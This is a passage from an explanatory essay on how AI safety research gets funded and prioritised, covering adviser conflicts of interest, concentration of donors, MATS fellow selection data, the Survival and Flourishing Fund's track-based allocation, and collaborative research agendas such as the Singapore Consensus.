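Critics of these arrangements can point out that the same people often appear in several roles. Shlegeris helped write the control part of the Alignment Project's list, is one of the expert advisers who, according to UK AISI, guide the project's research focus, and rated would-be mentors for MATS. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, also advises the project, and LawZero, the non-profit he founded, was among its first 60 winners. UK AISI gave the decisions to expert reviewers and a moderation board, and nothing it has published suggests that Bengio judged LawZero's proposal. MATS ignored advisers' ratings of themselves. Such rules address favouritism towards individuals but do less about shared opinions, because people who work together and read one another's papers may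 sincerely agree about what matters and all be wrong.

New funds don't always bring new judges or new money. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists Lightcone Commons, announced in 2026, which got its first money from Tallinn and Moskovitz, among others. A project that these two donors or their staff dislike has fewer possible sources of money than the number of funds suggests. AI Safety Camp was told that it got no main grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund partly because competition for money had grown after Open Philanthropy stopped funding one part of the community.

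The main defence is that somebody has to choose. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in the summer 2026 MATS programme, and the Alignment Project could fund one application in 13. UK AISI argues that without coordination, researchers would gather on the problems that are most appealing or easiest to make progress on, and neglect other necessary ones. Its remedy is to work out what a full argument for a system's safety would need, find the gaps, and turn them into problems that specialists in other fields can recognise as their own.

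There is evidence that this broadened the field. The Alignment Project's winners include the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, and the Stanford scientists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli. LawZero's plan for a new type of AI system also resembles the ambitious new approaches for which Open Philanthropy had set a high bar for funding. A researcher refused by one of these funders had a real chance with the other because their priorities differed.

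The quality of the selectors' judgement is harder to establish. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of five groups of applicants, compared what selectors knew about people with the marks that mentors later gave them. The applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in marks, depending on the year. A commercial programming test helped predict who got in, but not who did well in the programme. The comparison covers only people who were accepted, whose applications were probably all strong, so it understates how well the selectors could tell good applicants from bad. It still suggests that they could have swapped many successful applicants for others near the borderline with little loss. If so, funders and programmes could give some places to unusual topics without losing much.

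The Survival and Flourishing Fund's procedure lets its advisers disagree without having to compromise. In 2025 the fund divided them into three tracks, two of them devoted to freedom and fairness, and applicants could ask those two to consider their work. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* explains that each organisation's total was the sum of the three tracks' recommendations, plus an amount from an artificial "mean" adviser. An organisation that one track liked could therefore receive money, still paid by Tallinn, even if the other tracks gave it nothing.

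Longview and the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, both plan to give far more in 2026. If the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* is right about everyone's plans, Coefficient Giving's share of the funding will fall to a little over half, even though it expects to give $1 billion. Researchers would have more funders to choose from, but one of the largest would depend on the success of OpenAI, whose products they are supposed to examine.

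### Agendas with many authors

Researchers have also tried to set priorities together. In 2024 Usman Anwar and several dozen co-authors published an agenda for making language models safe, with 18 challenges and more than 200 questions. In May 2025 the organisers of a conference in Singapore published the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that drew on input from more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Both involved more people in the writing than any funder's call for proposals, but neither came with research funding.

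Funders later paid for much of the research proposed in both agendas, such as work on interpretability and on keeping control of capable systems. This is weak evidence that the agendas influenced funders, because almost any safety grant would fit somewhere in such broad agendas, and Open Philanthropy had already called for many of the same topics before the Singapore conference met. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* suggested other lists that applicants might consult, but its examples each came from a single organisation (Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research).

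The Alignment Project's list also had many authors, and funding followed. But its authors worked for or alongside the funder and were writing for a fund that already existed, so they did not have to persuade a donor afterwards, whereas Anwar's co-authors or the scientists in Singapore would have had to.
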